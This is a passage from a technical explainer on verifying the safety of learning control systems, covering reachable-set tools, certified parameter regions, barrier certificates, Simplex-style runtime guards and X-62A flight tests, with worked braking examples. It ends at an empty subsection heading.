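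The extra space in the shape can grow quickly. Suppose a set of states is a square that turns by 45 degrees at every step without changing size. A tool that uses upright boxes has to turn its previous box and draw a new one around it, and each new box is √2 times as wide as the last. After eight steps the true set is back in its original position, but the box is 16 times as wide as it was at the start.

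A tool can also lose track of the link between the controller and the state, just as interval bounds lose track of links inside a network. Suppose a controller halves a car's distance from the centre of its lane at each step, so that

x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.5·x(t).

If x starts between −1 and 1 m, it lies within 1 mm of the centre after ten steps. A tool that calculates the range of x and the range of the correction separately has to allow for a car on the far left whose controller steers it further left. The calculated range of x therefore grows by half at every step and reaches ±58 m after ten.

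Better tools reduce this growth by tracking how each quantity depends on the starting state. They can also split the starting set into small pieces and analyse each separately, because small sets grow less. Both methods take more computing time.

### What current tools can prove

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of a yearly competition on machines with neural controllers. The competition tested four tools on 12 benchmarks, some with several variants. In the table, "no proof" means the tool reported an inconclusive result.

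| Task | State variables | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance for 5 s when the car in front brakes | 6 | All four tools proved it, in 3.2 s or less |
| Steer a robot round an obstacle for 6 s, ordinary training | 4 | Two tools proved it, in 135 s and 412 s |
| The same task, with training against uncertain states | 4 | All four tools proved it, in 2 to 33 s |
| Bring a quadrotor to a set height within 5 s | 12 | Two tools proved it, in 33 s and 58 minutes; one had no proof |
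| Balance a pole on a cart within 8 s and hold it for 2 s | 4 | One tool proved it, for a starting set 40% as wide in each dimension |
| Keep a docking spacecraft below a speed limit for 40 s | 4 | No proof for the full starting set |

Tools succeeded with the 12-variable quadrotor and failed with the four-variable spacecraft, so the number of state variables doesn't explain the difficulty by itself. In the spacecraft docking task, simulations looked stable, but one tool's reachable set "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the speed limit, which depends nonlinearly on the spacecraft's position. In the cart task, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so the tool has to follow 500 decisions, each of which can widen the reachable set.

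The robot's results are the most useful for a developer who plans to release updates, because they show that changing how future versions are trained can make them easier to prove safe. One tool had to split the set of starting states into 640 pieces for the ordinary controller, but only 25 for the one trained against uncertainty.

All the networks had 1,000 neurons or fewer, and the results were essentially the same as in 2025. Progress has been faster on versions of these problems that advance in discrete steps. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, combined the bounds used for networks alone with similar bounds on the physics, and split the problem wherever the result was too loose. Their tool, CLIPPER, proved safety in six of the eight discrete problems that have a safe answer. It also computed reachable sets for four problems in which the controller breaks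 its specification. One proof took 0.7 seconds, compared with 562 and 984 seconds for two earlier tools of the same family. CLIPPER still failed on the quadrotor and the spacecraft. It encloses states in boxes aligned with the coordinate axes, and Akinwande and colleagues think this is why a competing tool was faster on tasks where the reachable set rotates.

### Adding the parameters to the state

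All these results are for frozen models. In a learning system, the parameters change as the machine moves, so the reachable set has to contain pairs (x, θ). The update rule L joins the physics:

R(t+1) = all pairs ( f(x, π(x; θ), w), L(θ, D) ) with (x, θ) in R(t), w in W and D in 𝒟

where 𝒟 is the set of all data that the system might have collected by then. If the learning rule reuses stored records, these belong to the state as well, because they affect the next parameters.

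Each parameter that the system can adjust adds a dimension to the grid, which makes the calculation much larger. A controller with four state variables and three adjustable gains needs a seven-dimensional grid, which has 10¹⁴ cells if each dimension is divided into 100. A small network can easily have 1,000 parameters, which would add 1,000 dimensions.

Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online*, made part of this calculation practical. They used a parameter to describe each change in a vehicle or its surroundings, such as stronger wind or weaker steering, and trained a network to approximate the backward reachable set for all values of the parameter at once. When conditions change, the vehicle looks up the set for the new value. In one simulation, a vehicle being chased by another had an engine failure that halved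 its maximum turning rate. It narrowly escaped when it switched to the new set, but collided when it kept using the old one.

When the engine failure halved the vehicle's steering, the state it was in became unsafe. The vehicle avoided failure only because the engine recovered in time. Proving safety at each fixed parameter value therefore doesn't prove that the system stays safe when the value changes. Borquez and colleagues treat the parameters as extra state variables that stay constant during each calculation. Their method is limited because it has no update rule, the designer has to foresee the kinds of change, and the learned sets are approximate.

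The set 𝒟 is harder to handle, because nobody knows what data the system will collect. Research on tampering with training data partly addresses this. *FullCert* (2024) computes a set that contains every model that could result if an attacker altered the training data within given limits. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes a method that keeps an interval for each parameter at every training step. Each interval contains every value the parameter could take if the training dataset differed from the real one in at most k records. This works when the developer already has most of the data. A fleet's driving records for next month don't exist yet, so k would have to be the size of the whole dataset.

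The intervals also tend to widen. A training step subtracts a multiple of the gradient, the direction in which the error grows fastest, from the parameters. The gradient depends on the parameters, but simple interval arithmetic treats the two as independent, just as it did with steering and lane position. *MIBP-Cert* (2024) reports that the bounds can explode even when the real training has settled, and keeps them tighter with a more exact calculation that takes longer.

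### A car that learns its braking strength

A small example shows how the combined calculation works. A car drives at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and its true braking strength is 5 m/s², so it needs 10 m to stop. It doesn't know the true strength and uses an estimate b̂, which it learns from earlier stops. It starts to brake when the distance to the obstacle is

50/b̂ + 2 metres,

which is the stopping distance it calculates plus a 2 m margin. The car avoids a collision if this is at least 10 m. That requires 50/b̂ ≥ 8, or b̂ ≤ 6.25.

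The estimate starts at 5, and each update can raise it by at most 0.2. Future data is unknown, so the proof has to assume the largest rise at every update. After k updates, the highest reachable estimate is 5 + 0.2k.

| Updates | Highest reachable b̂ | Braking starts at | Distance to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 12.00 m | 2.00 m |
| 3 | 5.6 | 10.93 m | 0.93 m |
| 6 | 6.2 | 10.06 m | 0.06 m |
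| 7 | 6.4 | 9.81 m | −0.19 m |
| Any number, with b̂ capped at 6.25 | 6.25 | 10.00 m | 0.00 m |

The engineer can prove safety for six updates, but at the seventh the reachable set includes a collision at about 1.4 m/s. Real data might never push the estimate that high, but the stated assumptions allow it. Smaller steps would only delay the problem. With updates of 0.02, the estimate would pass the same limit at the 63rd step.

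With a cap of 6.25, the worst case stays safe however many updates the car makes. The engineer doesn't need to know anything about the data or the learning rule, only that the car enforces the cap. The proof still depends on the true braking strength. If rain lowers it to 4 m/s², the cap has to drop to about 4.76, below even the original estimate.

### Keeping the parameters within bounds

The cap in this example is a certified parameter region for the whole machine. For a more complex system, the engineer chooses a region T and computes the reachable set as if θ could take any value in T at every step. The calculation then doesn't depend on the update rule or the future data, and the proof covers jumps between values as well as the values themselves. The proof assumes that the software keeps θ inside T and that the physics model is correct. If T is large, the over-approximation may grow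 too quickly to prove anything, but making T small limits how much the system can learn.

The permitted region can also depend on the current state. *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (2026) uses a function V that measures how far a machine is from its intended motion. At each moment, the only permitted parameters are those that make V shrink fast enough, and the software moves any other proposal to the nearest permitted value. As a result,

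V(x(t)) ≤ V(x(0))·e^(−αt)

where α is the required rate. The same V applies to all parameters, so switching between them can't undo earlier progress. The method stops working if the machine reaches a state in which no parameters meet the condition, for example because its motors are already at full power.

Some proofs about controllers that change establish only stability. *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* (2026) gives conditions under which a system can switch between neural controllers and still keep its motion bounded when disturbances are bounded. This rules out oscillations that grow without limit, but it doesn't rule out collisions, because a car could still hit a wall that lies within those bounds.

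### Treating the learned part as a disturbance

An engineer can bound what the learned component is able to do instead of bounding its parameters. Suppose an ordinary controller starts to brake 12 m from an obstacle, and a neural network is allowed to delay braking by up to 0.2 seconds to make the ride smoother. At 10 m/s, the car travels at most 2 m during the delay, which leaves the 10 m it needs to stop. The proof treats the delay as a disturbance that can take any value up to 0.2 seconds, so it holds for a network of any size, however often the developer retrains it.

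This approach assumes that something outside the network enforces the limit, which also restricts what the network can achieve by learning. A network that is allowed to shift braking by at most a fifth of a second can make a stop more comfortable, but it can't respond properly to an icy road.

Engineers can also use a disturbance to represent what they don't know about the physics, and narrow its range as data come in. Bansal and colleagues describe a quadrotor that learned to fly by trial and error this way. The safety analysis used a very simple model of the aircraft and updated its estimate of the remaining error during flight. The quadrotor didn't crash while learning, and it retreated from a strong disturbance the researchers introduced. However, the guarantee becomes partly statistical because the range comes from past flights. It fails if a gust exceeds the range before the system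 can widen it.

### Proving a short horizon and recomputing

A machine can also prove that it is safe for the next few seconds and repeat the calculation as it runs. The parameters hardly change in that period, and over-approximations have less time to grow. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes a tool designed to be fast enough for this repeated planning. In the braking example, suppose the estimate has reached only 5.3 after several updates. A new calculation from this value proves safety for four more updates, whatever the data. From 6.2, the calculation can't prove safety for even one more update, so the car has to reject the next one.

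The calculation has to finish in time. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), which tested reachability checks on autonomous vehicles, stresses that a result is sound only if the whole check finishes before the system issues the result. Extra time lets the program tighten the reachable set and raise fewer false alarms. The checks treat every place a moving obstacle could be as unsafe, so the proof also depends on the engineers' assumptions about other vehicles.

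A check with a short horizon can also miss a crash that the car can no longer avoid. At 30 m/s, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 90 m to stop. If an obstacle is 80 m ahead, a two-second check finds no collision, because the car covers only 60 m in that time. Each check must therefore also show that the car will still be able to stop in time at the end of the period. The car also needs a safe action ready in case the next check fails or runs late.

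### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate can prove safety without computing the reachable set at all. It is a function B that gives each state a number, roughly a measure of how close the state is to danger. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, use this definition for systems with random disturbances:

- B(x) ≥ 0 for every state x;
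- B(x) ≥ 1 for every state outside the safe set;
- E[B(next state) | current state x] ≤ B(x), so from any state in the safe set, B doesn't rise on average in one step.

If such a function exists and the system starts at x₀, then

P(the system always stays in the safe set) ≥ 1 − B(x₀).

The bound follows in a few steps:

1. Imagine that the system freezes when it leaves the safe set. B then keeps its value at that moment, which is at least 1.
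2. B doesn't rise on average at any step, so its average after n steps is at most B(x₀).
3. Let p be the chance that the system has left the safe set by step n. Those cases contribute at least p × 1 to the average of B, and the others can't contribute less than 0. Therefore p ≤ B(x₀).
4. This is true for every n, so the chance of ever leaving is at most B(x₀).

If the system has no randomness, the third condition means that B never rises along any path, so a system that starts with B below 1 can't become unsafe.

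Suppose a delivery robot moves along a platform. Each second it drifts one step towards the edge with probability 1/3 or one step away with probability 2/3. Let B = (1/2)ᵈ, where d is the number of steps to the edge. One step closer doubles B and one step away halves it, so the average value of B after a second is (1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2)·B = B. All three conditions hold, so a robot that starts ten steps from the edge has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of ever falling off.

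Now suppose that an update raises the chance of drifting towards the edge from 1/3 to 0.4. The average of B then grows by 10% each second, and the certificate no longer applies. The true chance of a fall rises to (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%. This is 18 times as high as before the update, although the robot still drifts away from the edge on average.

To cover updates in advance, the developer needs one function B that meets the third condition for every permitted parameter value. In this example, B = (2/3)ᵈ works for any drift probability up to 0.4. Its guarantee is weaker, at 1.7%, but it holds even if the parameters change every second, because the proof requires only that B doesn't rise on average at each step. A separate certificate for each version doesn't give this protection, since B could jump when the system switches versions.

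A barrier certificate avoids the step-by-step growth of over-approximations, but no general method can find one for every safe system. Developers often train a neural network to serve as B. Cao and colleagues warn that the third condition may then appear to hold on the training data but fail elsewhere. Even a correct certificate depends on the physics and on how likely each disturbance is. If wind on the platform makes the robot drift towards the edge more than 40% of the time, the 1.7% bound fails even if the robot's software has not changed. The developer therefore also has to test the certificate while the robot is in use.

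## Guarding the learned component with a verified fallback

Several of the proofs so far hold only if something outside the learned component keeps it within a limit. A runtime guard can do this. This simple, checked component overrides the learned one when safety is at risk and hands control to a verified fallback controller. The developer can then retrain the learned component without redoing the safety proof, as long as the guard, the fallback and the machine stay the same.

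### The Simplex design

The best-known design of this kind is Simplex, which Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out in 2001. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other. An early motive was to make upgrades safer, since factories and armed forces kept outdated computers rather than risk a faulty replacement that could halt production or ruin a mission.

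In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with two sorting programs, a slow one that engineers have verified and a fast one that they can't verify. The fast program may rearrange the items in a list but can't add, delete or alter any. If it finishes in time and a quick check confirms that the items are in order, the system uses the result. Otherwise the slow program sorts the list. The output is always correct, however the fast program works, and would be even if a person took its place.

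Control is harder, because there is often no quick way to check whether a steering command is correct. Sha's answer is to accept a command of unknown quality as long as the fallback could still recover afterwards. At each step:

1. The learned component proposes an action.
2. A decision rule works out every state that the action could lead to by the next check, allowing for disturbances.
3. If the fallback could keep the machine safe from all of those states, the action goes ahead.
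4. If not, the fallback takes over immediately, while it still can.

Let S be a set of safe states that the machine never leaves while the fallback k is in control. (A backward reachable set gives one way to find S.) The action is then

- u = π(x; θ), if f(x, π(x; θ), w) is in S for every disturbance w in W;
- u = k(x) otherwise.

Suppose the machine starts in S. The rule allows a learned action only if the next state is in S, and the fallback keeps the machine in S by the definition of S. The machine therefore never leaves S. This argument doesn't depend on θ, so it holds whether the network is well trained, badly trained or changing every second.

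The Boeing 777 uses a related design. Its normal controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller is based on control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years when Sha wrote. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in conditions where the secondary one could still stabilise it. Aviation engineers call the general approach runtime assurance, and ASTM International has published a standard practice for it, F3269.

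An alternative is to build several controllers and let them vote. According to Foo's summary, Sha argued in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* that reliability depends less on such diversity than on a simple, reliable core. This argument especially applies to learned components, since three networks trained on the same records can all miss the same pedestrian.

### When the fallback has to take over

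A car is travelling at 10 m/s, and its fallback brakes as hard as the road allows. Roads in the operating domain allow at least 4 m/s² of braking, and 0.2 seconds can pass between the last safe check and the moment the brakes take effect. The car covers 2 m during the delay and, as before, 12.5 m while braking, so the fallback has to take over by the time the obstacle is 14.5 m away.

On a dry road where the car can brake at 5 m/s², an alert driver could start braking at 10 m. The guard acts 4.5 m earlier, of which 2 m covers the delay and 2.5 m allows for poor grip, so that the proof also holds in the rain.

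The figure of 14.5 m assumes that the car doesn't speed up during the delay. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, allow for this in their model of a train that has to stop before a fixed point. The distance it needs is

vT + ½AT² + (v + AT)²/(2B)

where v is the speed, T the longest time until the next check, A the highest acceleration and B the braking strength. If the learned component in the car can accelerate at 2 m/s² for the full 0.2 seconds, the fallback has to take over by 15.6 m. The guard has to assume the worst action available to the learner, so limiting how hard the learner can accelerate lets the guard wait longer.

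### What has to be true

The proof requires no assumptions about the learned component, but it requires many about everything else. In each row of this table, one of those assumptions is wrong, and the guard takes over when its reading is 14.5 m.

| Assumption | What goes wrong | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| The physical model is correct | Ice reduces braking to 1 m/s² | 8.7 m/s |
| The sensors are accurate | The obstacle is 2 m nearer than measured | 4.0 m/s |
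| The guard acts in time | An overloaded computer adds half a second | 6.3 m/s |
| The fallback works | A brake fault halves its strength to 2 m/s² | 7.1 m/s |

Sha adds the condition that faults in the learned software must not be able to corrupt the guard or the fallback. If the learned program runs on the same computer as the guard, it could overwrite the guard's memory or use up its processing time. Sha and his collaborators worked on putting the fallback into a hardware chip, where operating-system faults couldn't affect it.

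Engineers can make the check fast enough by doing most of the calculation beforehand. *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems* (Baheri, Ren and colleagues, 2022) proposes storing tables of how far a drone can move from each range of starting speeds and accelerations, typically over the next 5 to 20 seconds. In flight, the monitor only has to look up the right entry and add it to the current position.

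The fallback also has to be safe in the situation where it takes over. A car's fallback can usually end in a stop, but an aircraft's has to end in a manoeuvre it can sustain, such as level flight. Even an apparently safe manoeuvre can do harm, as when the robotaxi described earlier pulled over with a pedestrian underneath. A proof that the fallback always reaches the kerb would not have ruled out that harm.

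### Guards that improve with data

A guard that assumes 4 m/s² of braking will still brake early after a month of driving on dry roads. Researchers have therefore built guards that use measurements to become less cautious. Such a guard also learns in use, so its own changes must be proved safe.

Early work kept the learner inside a safe set. In *Guaranteed Safe Online Learning via Reachability* (2012), Gillula and Tomlin had a quadrotor keep a ground vehicle in view while learning how the vehicle moved. The safety analysis assumed only known limits on the vehicle's motion, so it didn't depend on what the quadrotor had learned. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2019), Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues also revised the safe set using flight data. Their guard took over if the quadrotor reached the edge of the set, or if new measurements cast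 doubt on the model used to calculate it. The quadrotor described earlier that learned to fly by trial and error used this guard.

Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, started with a small region in which they could prove a controller stable. Collecting data inside that region reduced the learner's uncertainty about the physics, which let them extend the proof to a larger region. They used the method to train a neural network to balance a simulated pendulum, which never fell during training.

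Both later methods use Gaussian processes, which fit a curve to data and put an error band around it. The band is narrow near past measurements and wide elsewhere. Its width also depends on how smooth the designer assumes the true curve to be. Feng and colleagues object that such assumptions are nearly impossible to check by experiment. They prefer explicit limits, such as a maximum change in a railway's slope per metre, which a surveyor could measure.

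An adaptive shield for a train uses a proof that contains symbols for unknown quantities, such as an upper bound on the slope. The proof holds for any correct value of the bound, so the shield needs no new proof when it replaces cautious bounds with tighter ones as the train runs.

Measurements contain noise, so each new bound has some chance of being wrong. The designer sets a safety budget, the total chance of failure that is acceptable, and each update of a bound spends part of it. In the car example, suppose the braking measurements have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². If n independent measurements average 5 m/s², the shield can use

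5 − 5.61 × 0.5/√n

as a lower bound, with a 1 in 100 million chance of error. One measurement gives only 2.2 m/s², which is worse than the 4 m/s² already assumed. A hundred give 4.72 m/s², so the fallback can wait until 12.6 m instead of 14.5 m. If the total budget is 1 in 10 million, the shield can afford ten such updates. After that it keeps its latest bounds and goes on protecting the car.

A learned program can choose when to use the budget and which measurements to combine, but it must choose before it reads their values. Otherwise it could discard the unfavourable ones and obtain a bound that is too optimistic. The shield also does not reuse a measurement at a later step, because earlier results may have influenced where the machine went next. Both rules prevent the kind of error that arises when a developer chooses and certifies a parameter region with the same data.

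Feng and colleagues compared learners with no shield, with an adaptive shield and with a fixed shield. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Simulated task | Score, no shield | Score, adaptive shield | Score, fixed shield | Training crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Train on irregular tracks with accurate sensors | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
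| Train on regular tracks with noisy sensors | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

The shielded learners never crashed. Without a shield, the aircraft controller crashed an average of 25 times in 10,000 test steps, even after training. In the hill task, adaptation recovered about half of the score lost with the fixed shield, and in the aircraft task it recovered nearly all of it. In the bridge task, the robot learned to walk to the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge. With a fixed shield, it could not use what it saw to cross.

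The simulated worlds satisfied the shields' assumptions, so the absence of crashes supports the proofs and the software but isn't evidence about real railways. The shields also took expert work. Of the 32 statements that needed proof, 27 could be proved automatically or nearly so, and an experienced user could prove each of the other five in under an hour. Running the shields added less than 15% to training time.

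The method has a more basic limit for machines that stay in service for years. New data can tighten a bound but never loosen it, because the proof treats the unknown quantities as fixed. If the car has learned the figure of 4.72 m/s² on a dry road, the shield takes over too late in the rain. The designer would have to detect each change in the weather, treat it as a new environment and go back to the cautious bound. Fisac and colleagues' guard can become more cautious, but only after measurements show that its model has failed.

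### The X-62A flights

The X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies in California, has been used to test how quickly learned software can change behind a fixed guard. AI agents flew it on 12 test flights in December 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. Some fought a simulated opponent at long range, while others practised dogfighting, or close-range air combat, against simulated aircraft flown by AI.

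In September 2023 the agents flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. They began with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*).

The aircraft already had a system of "safety trips" from the late 1990s, which monitors over 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the jet approaches a limit, the system disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot on board. The school upgraded the computers for AI in 2022 but did not change the safety trips. Bill Gray, its chief test pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots" but rated every flight as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16.

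Over 21 flights the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Engineers could replace one agent with another in minutes, or update an agent with data from a flight and fly the new version within hours. Defense News (2024) reports that they sometimes uploaded software while the jet was in the air. No regulator could have assured each version separately in the time available. The team could work this fast because the evidence for safety was mostly about the guard, which didn't change.

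*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that teams still tested new agents in simulation and then on the real hardware before a live flight. The guard therefore replaced only part of the evidence a new version would otherwise need.

The safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights, which is encouraging but limited evidence. Kohler doesn't give the number of automatic safety trips. Even if there were no interventions of any kind in all 21 flights, the true intervention rate could still be as high as 13% per flight, at 95% confidence. The programme's managers declined to tell Defense News how often the AI beat the human pilot, so there is better public evidence about the safety of the tests than about the agents' skill.

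The X-62A also had a test pilot ready to take over, a fallback that most learning systems lack. A car with no one at the wheel has to reach a safe state by itself, among people who haven't agreed to take part in a test.

In April 2026, agents flying the X-62 VISTA used live data from an infrared sensor in a pod to carry out 27 intercepts of airborne targets on eight flights, as D'Urso (2026) reports in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*. Adding a pod changes an aircraft's weight and drag, so engineers have to recheck the guard's limits, which they don't have to do when they change the agent. By July 2026, an agent was also controlling an F-16 from the ordinary fleet that engineers had converted for such tests, according to the US defence research agency DARPA (2026).

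### Guards that intervene too often

A guard that takes over completely can interrupt the task and unsettle the people on board. Gray said that after a safety trip on the X-62A, "things still look like they're going bad initially". Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* that recovery controllers are designed to be safe but likely to disrupt the mission. They propose training the switch to recognise unsafe situations more accurately. This could avoid needless takeovers, but the Simplex proof requires a verified decision rule. A learned switch can therefore safely trigger the fallback before the verified limit, but it must not delay the fallback beyond that limit.

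Another solution is to mix the two controllers instead of switching between them. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe such a guard, called Guardrails. At each moment it simulates what would happen if the fallback took over now. It records the smallest safety margin h along that path and checks that the path ends in a safe condition. The action is then

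(1 − λ) × the proposed action + λ × the fallback action, where λ = e^(−βh)

and β sets how suddenly the guard acts. When h is large, λ is almost 0 and the proposed action passes through. When h reaches 0, λ is 1 and the fallback has full control.

In the car example, let h be the distance to spare in metres and let β be 1. The learned component outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s², and the fallback would brake at 4 m/s². With 5 m to spare, λ is less than 1% and the car accelerates at almost 2 m/s². With 1 m to spare, λ is 37% and the car slows gently, at 0.2 m/s². It brakes at the full 4 m/s² only when there is no distance to spare.

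Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62A in September 2024, in 14 scenarios over five flights. A human pilot tried to break the limits. The fallback was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, which takes the aircraft away from a boundary. In one test the permitted altitude was between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. The pilot tried to fly through the ceiling and then the floor, and the aircraft stayed between them.

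The test of g-force limits was less exact. The guard held the commanded load between 0.2 and 4 g, but the measured load went past the limits by fractions of a g. The simplified aircraft model didn't account for such overshoots or for wind. A designer can deal with a small overshoot by setting the software's limit slightly inside the real one, once flight tests have shown how large the overshoot gets.

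The guardrails in these flights supervised a person, so the flights aren't direct evidence about a learned pilot. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports a closer test, an earlier simulation that put a related guard around a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to fly a simulated X-62A.

### Learners that come to rely on the guard

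A guard can also prevent the learner from learning from its mistakes. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, when the shield rejected an action, the program carried out the fallback but recorded the rejected action in the training data. If the learner proposed accelerating towards an obstacle and the fallback braked instead, acceleration would therefore be recorded with the score for braking. Training on such data does little to teach the learner to brake by itself.

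The learner needs to brake well without the guard because the guard will sometimes fail. Suppose the guard misses one obstacle in 1,000. If the learner brakes correctly by itself 99% of the time and the two fail independently, the car hits one obstacle in 100,000. If the learner has come to leave all braking to the guard, the car hits one in 1,000.

The developer can penalize the learned component during training whenever the guard intervenes. This is less risky than relying on a penalty alone to prevent harm, because the guard still enforces the limit if the developer chooses the wrong weight for the penalty. The developer can also run each new version in simulation with the guard switched off, and separately compare how often the guard overrides the old and new versions when it is on. If an update doubles the number of overrides, the machine may still meet its constraint, but it is less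 protected if the guard fails.

### Hazards the guard cannot sense

If a car's guard gets its list of obstacles from the same camera network as the learned driver, both will miss any pedestrian the network misses, and the guard will allow every action as if the road were clear. A separate sensor, such as radar, makes a shared miss less likely. The guard can also treat any space that the sensors haven't confirmed to be empty as an obstacle. With a clear view of only 10 m, the car in the earlier example would then have to slow to about 8.2 m/s. This protects people hidden behind a parked van, but not a person standing where the sensor wrongly reports empty road.

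Other hazards are visible but behave in ways the proof didn't allow for. Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016), in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, studied a delivery robot that calculates when to brake from an assumed top speed for moving obstacles. If an obstacle moves faster than that, the robot brakes too late. They added a monitor that compares the assumption with what the robot observes and stops the robot if the assumption is wrong. This helps only if the robot sees the fast obstacle from far enough away. They also verified only a modest constraint, that the robot is not moving when a collision happens.

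A guard can't work out when its fallback would still succeed unless there is some limit on what another vehicle might do. Baheri and colleagues' monitor covers fixed obstacles, flight boundaries and other aircraft under known control, but they leave aircraft that are neither controllable nor predictable to later research. Feng and colleagues' aircraft shield partly addresses this problem by treating the other aircraft as hostile until its movements identify it as one that follows the collision-avoidance rules, and only then allowing a gentler manoeuvre.

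## Stating the safety claim so that data can refute it

A runtime guard can work as designed and still fail because the road is icier than its proof assumed. To recognise such a failure early, the developer must decide beforehand what evidence would show that the safety claim is false. "The system is safe" is too vague, because almost any observation is compatible with it. A refutable claim names the quantity to measure and its limit, the operating domain, the model version, the observation that would refute the claim and the action to take if it is refuted.

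### A bad claim and a good one

Suppose a developer has retrained a pedestrian detector and writes: "The new detector is highly reliable in normal conditions, and we will monitor it closely." After an accident, the developer can reply that the conditions weren't normal, or that "reliable" never meant perfect. Here is a better version:

| Part of the claim | Content |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of pedestrians within 40 m that the detector misses |
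| Operating domain | City streets with limits up to 50 km/h, day and night, no snow |
| Limit | 1 in 10,000 |
| Model version | 5.2 |
| Refuting observation | Seven or more misses in a random sample of 30,000 pedestrians, found by human reviewers using a second sensor |
| Action | Return every car to version 5.1 within a day |

If the true miss rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, the reviewers will find three misses on average, and the chance of seven or more is 3.4%. This is the test's false-alarm rate, the chance that it rejects a true claim. If the true rate is three times the limit, the test rejects the claim 79% of the time, so a detector that bad still has about a one in five chance of passing. A larger sample would reduce both errors.

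Passing this test doesn't establish the claim. A sample with no misses would be good evidence that the rate is within the limit, but one to six misses would leave it unclear whether it is. A developer who treated "not refuted" as "proved" could pass almost any detector by testing it on only ten pedestrians.

A device that updates itself every minute has no lasting version number, so its safety claim has to specify the learning rule and the certified parameter region instead. A parameter outside that region immediately refutes the claim.

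### Keeping records that can refute a claim

The developer also needs records detailed enough to apply the test. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a log for a monitor that either allows a car's planned action or intervenes. Each entry contains the monitor's decision, its inputs, the software version and the driving conditions. Reviewers then add the correct decision to each entry.

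In one invented example, a log covers 50,000 decisions by version 5.2 on dry city streets in daylight, with two needless interventions and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only "four failures", the number of missed dangers could be anything from zero to four. Salako and Muhammad show that such coarse records can lead even an assessor who tries to be cautious to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

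Working out the correct decision is harder when the monitor intervened. If the car braked and no crash followed, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Reviewers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually in a simulation, and the answer then depends on how well the simulation predicts the behavior of other road users.

### Refuting the assumptions behind a proof

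A proof about a physical system has the form "if the world behaves like this, the system stays safe". Data can refute the assumption about the world, but not the proof itself. Fulton and Platzer (2019) use this in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* by giving the learner several candidate models of the world, each with a control program and a computer-checked proof that the program is safe if that model is right.

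A theorem prover turns each candidate into two quick checks. One tests whether the model's control program permits a proposed action, and the other tests whether the system's latest movement agrees with the model. At every step:

1. The program compares the latest movement with each remaining model and deletes the models it contradicts.
2. It lists the actions that all the remaining models permit.
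3. The learner chooses from that list.

The safety proof assumes that one candidate model is accurate. No observation contradicts that model, so the program never deletes it. The learner can therefore choose only actions that the accurate model permits, and that model's proof shows that these actions are safe.

For example, a car travelling at 10 m/s might have three candidate models, in which full braking slows it by 2, 4 or 5 m/s², give or take 0.3. The nominal stopping distances are 25, 12.5 and 10 m. At first the car has to assume the weakest braking and start to brake 25 m before the point where it must stop, plus a little for the tolerance. It then brakes fully for a moment on an empty road and measures 4.1 m/s². This measurement contradicts the first and last models, so from then on the car can wait until it is about 12.5 m away.

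Driving at a steady speed would never have separated the three models. Fulton and Platzer therefore also describe a version that favors safe actions that help eliminate models. They prove that the probability of having eliminated the wrong models approaches 1 over time if every state has a safe action that would rule out each of them.

In a simulated cruise control where an unknown factor altered the car's acceleration, the method had no crashes over 1,000 training runs, compared with 204 for an earlier method that relied on a single model. The candidates included the true factor, so the experiment confirms that the method works when its main assumption holds.

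### When every candidate model is wrong

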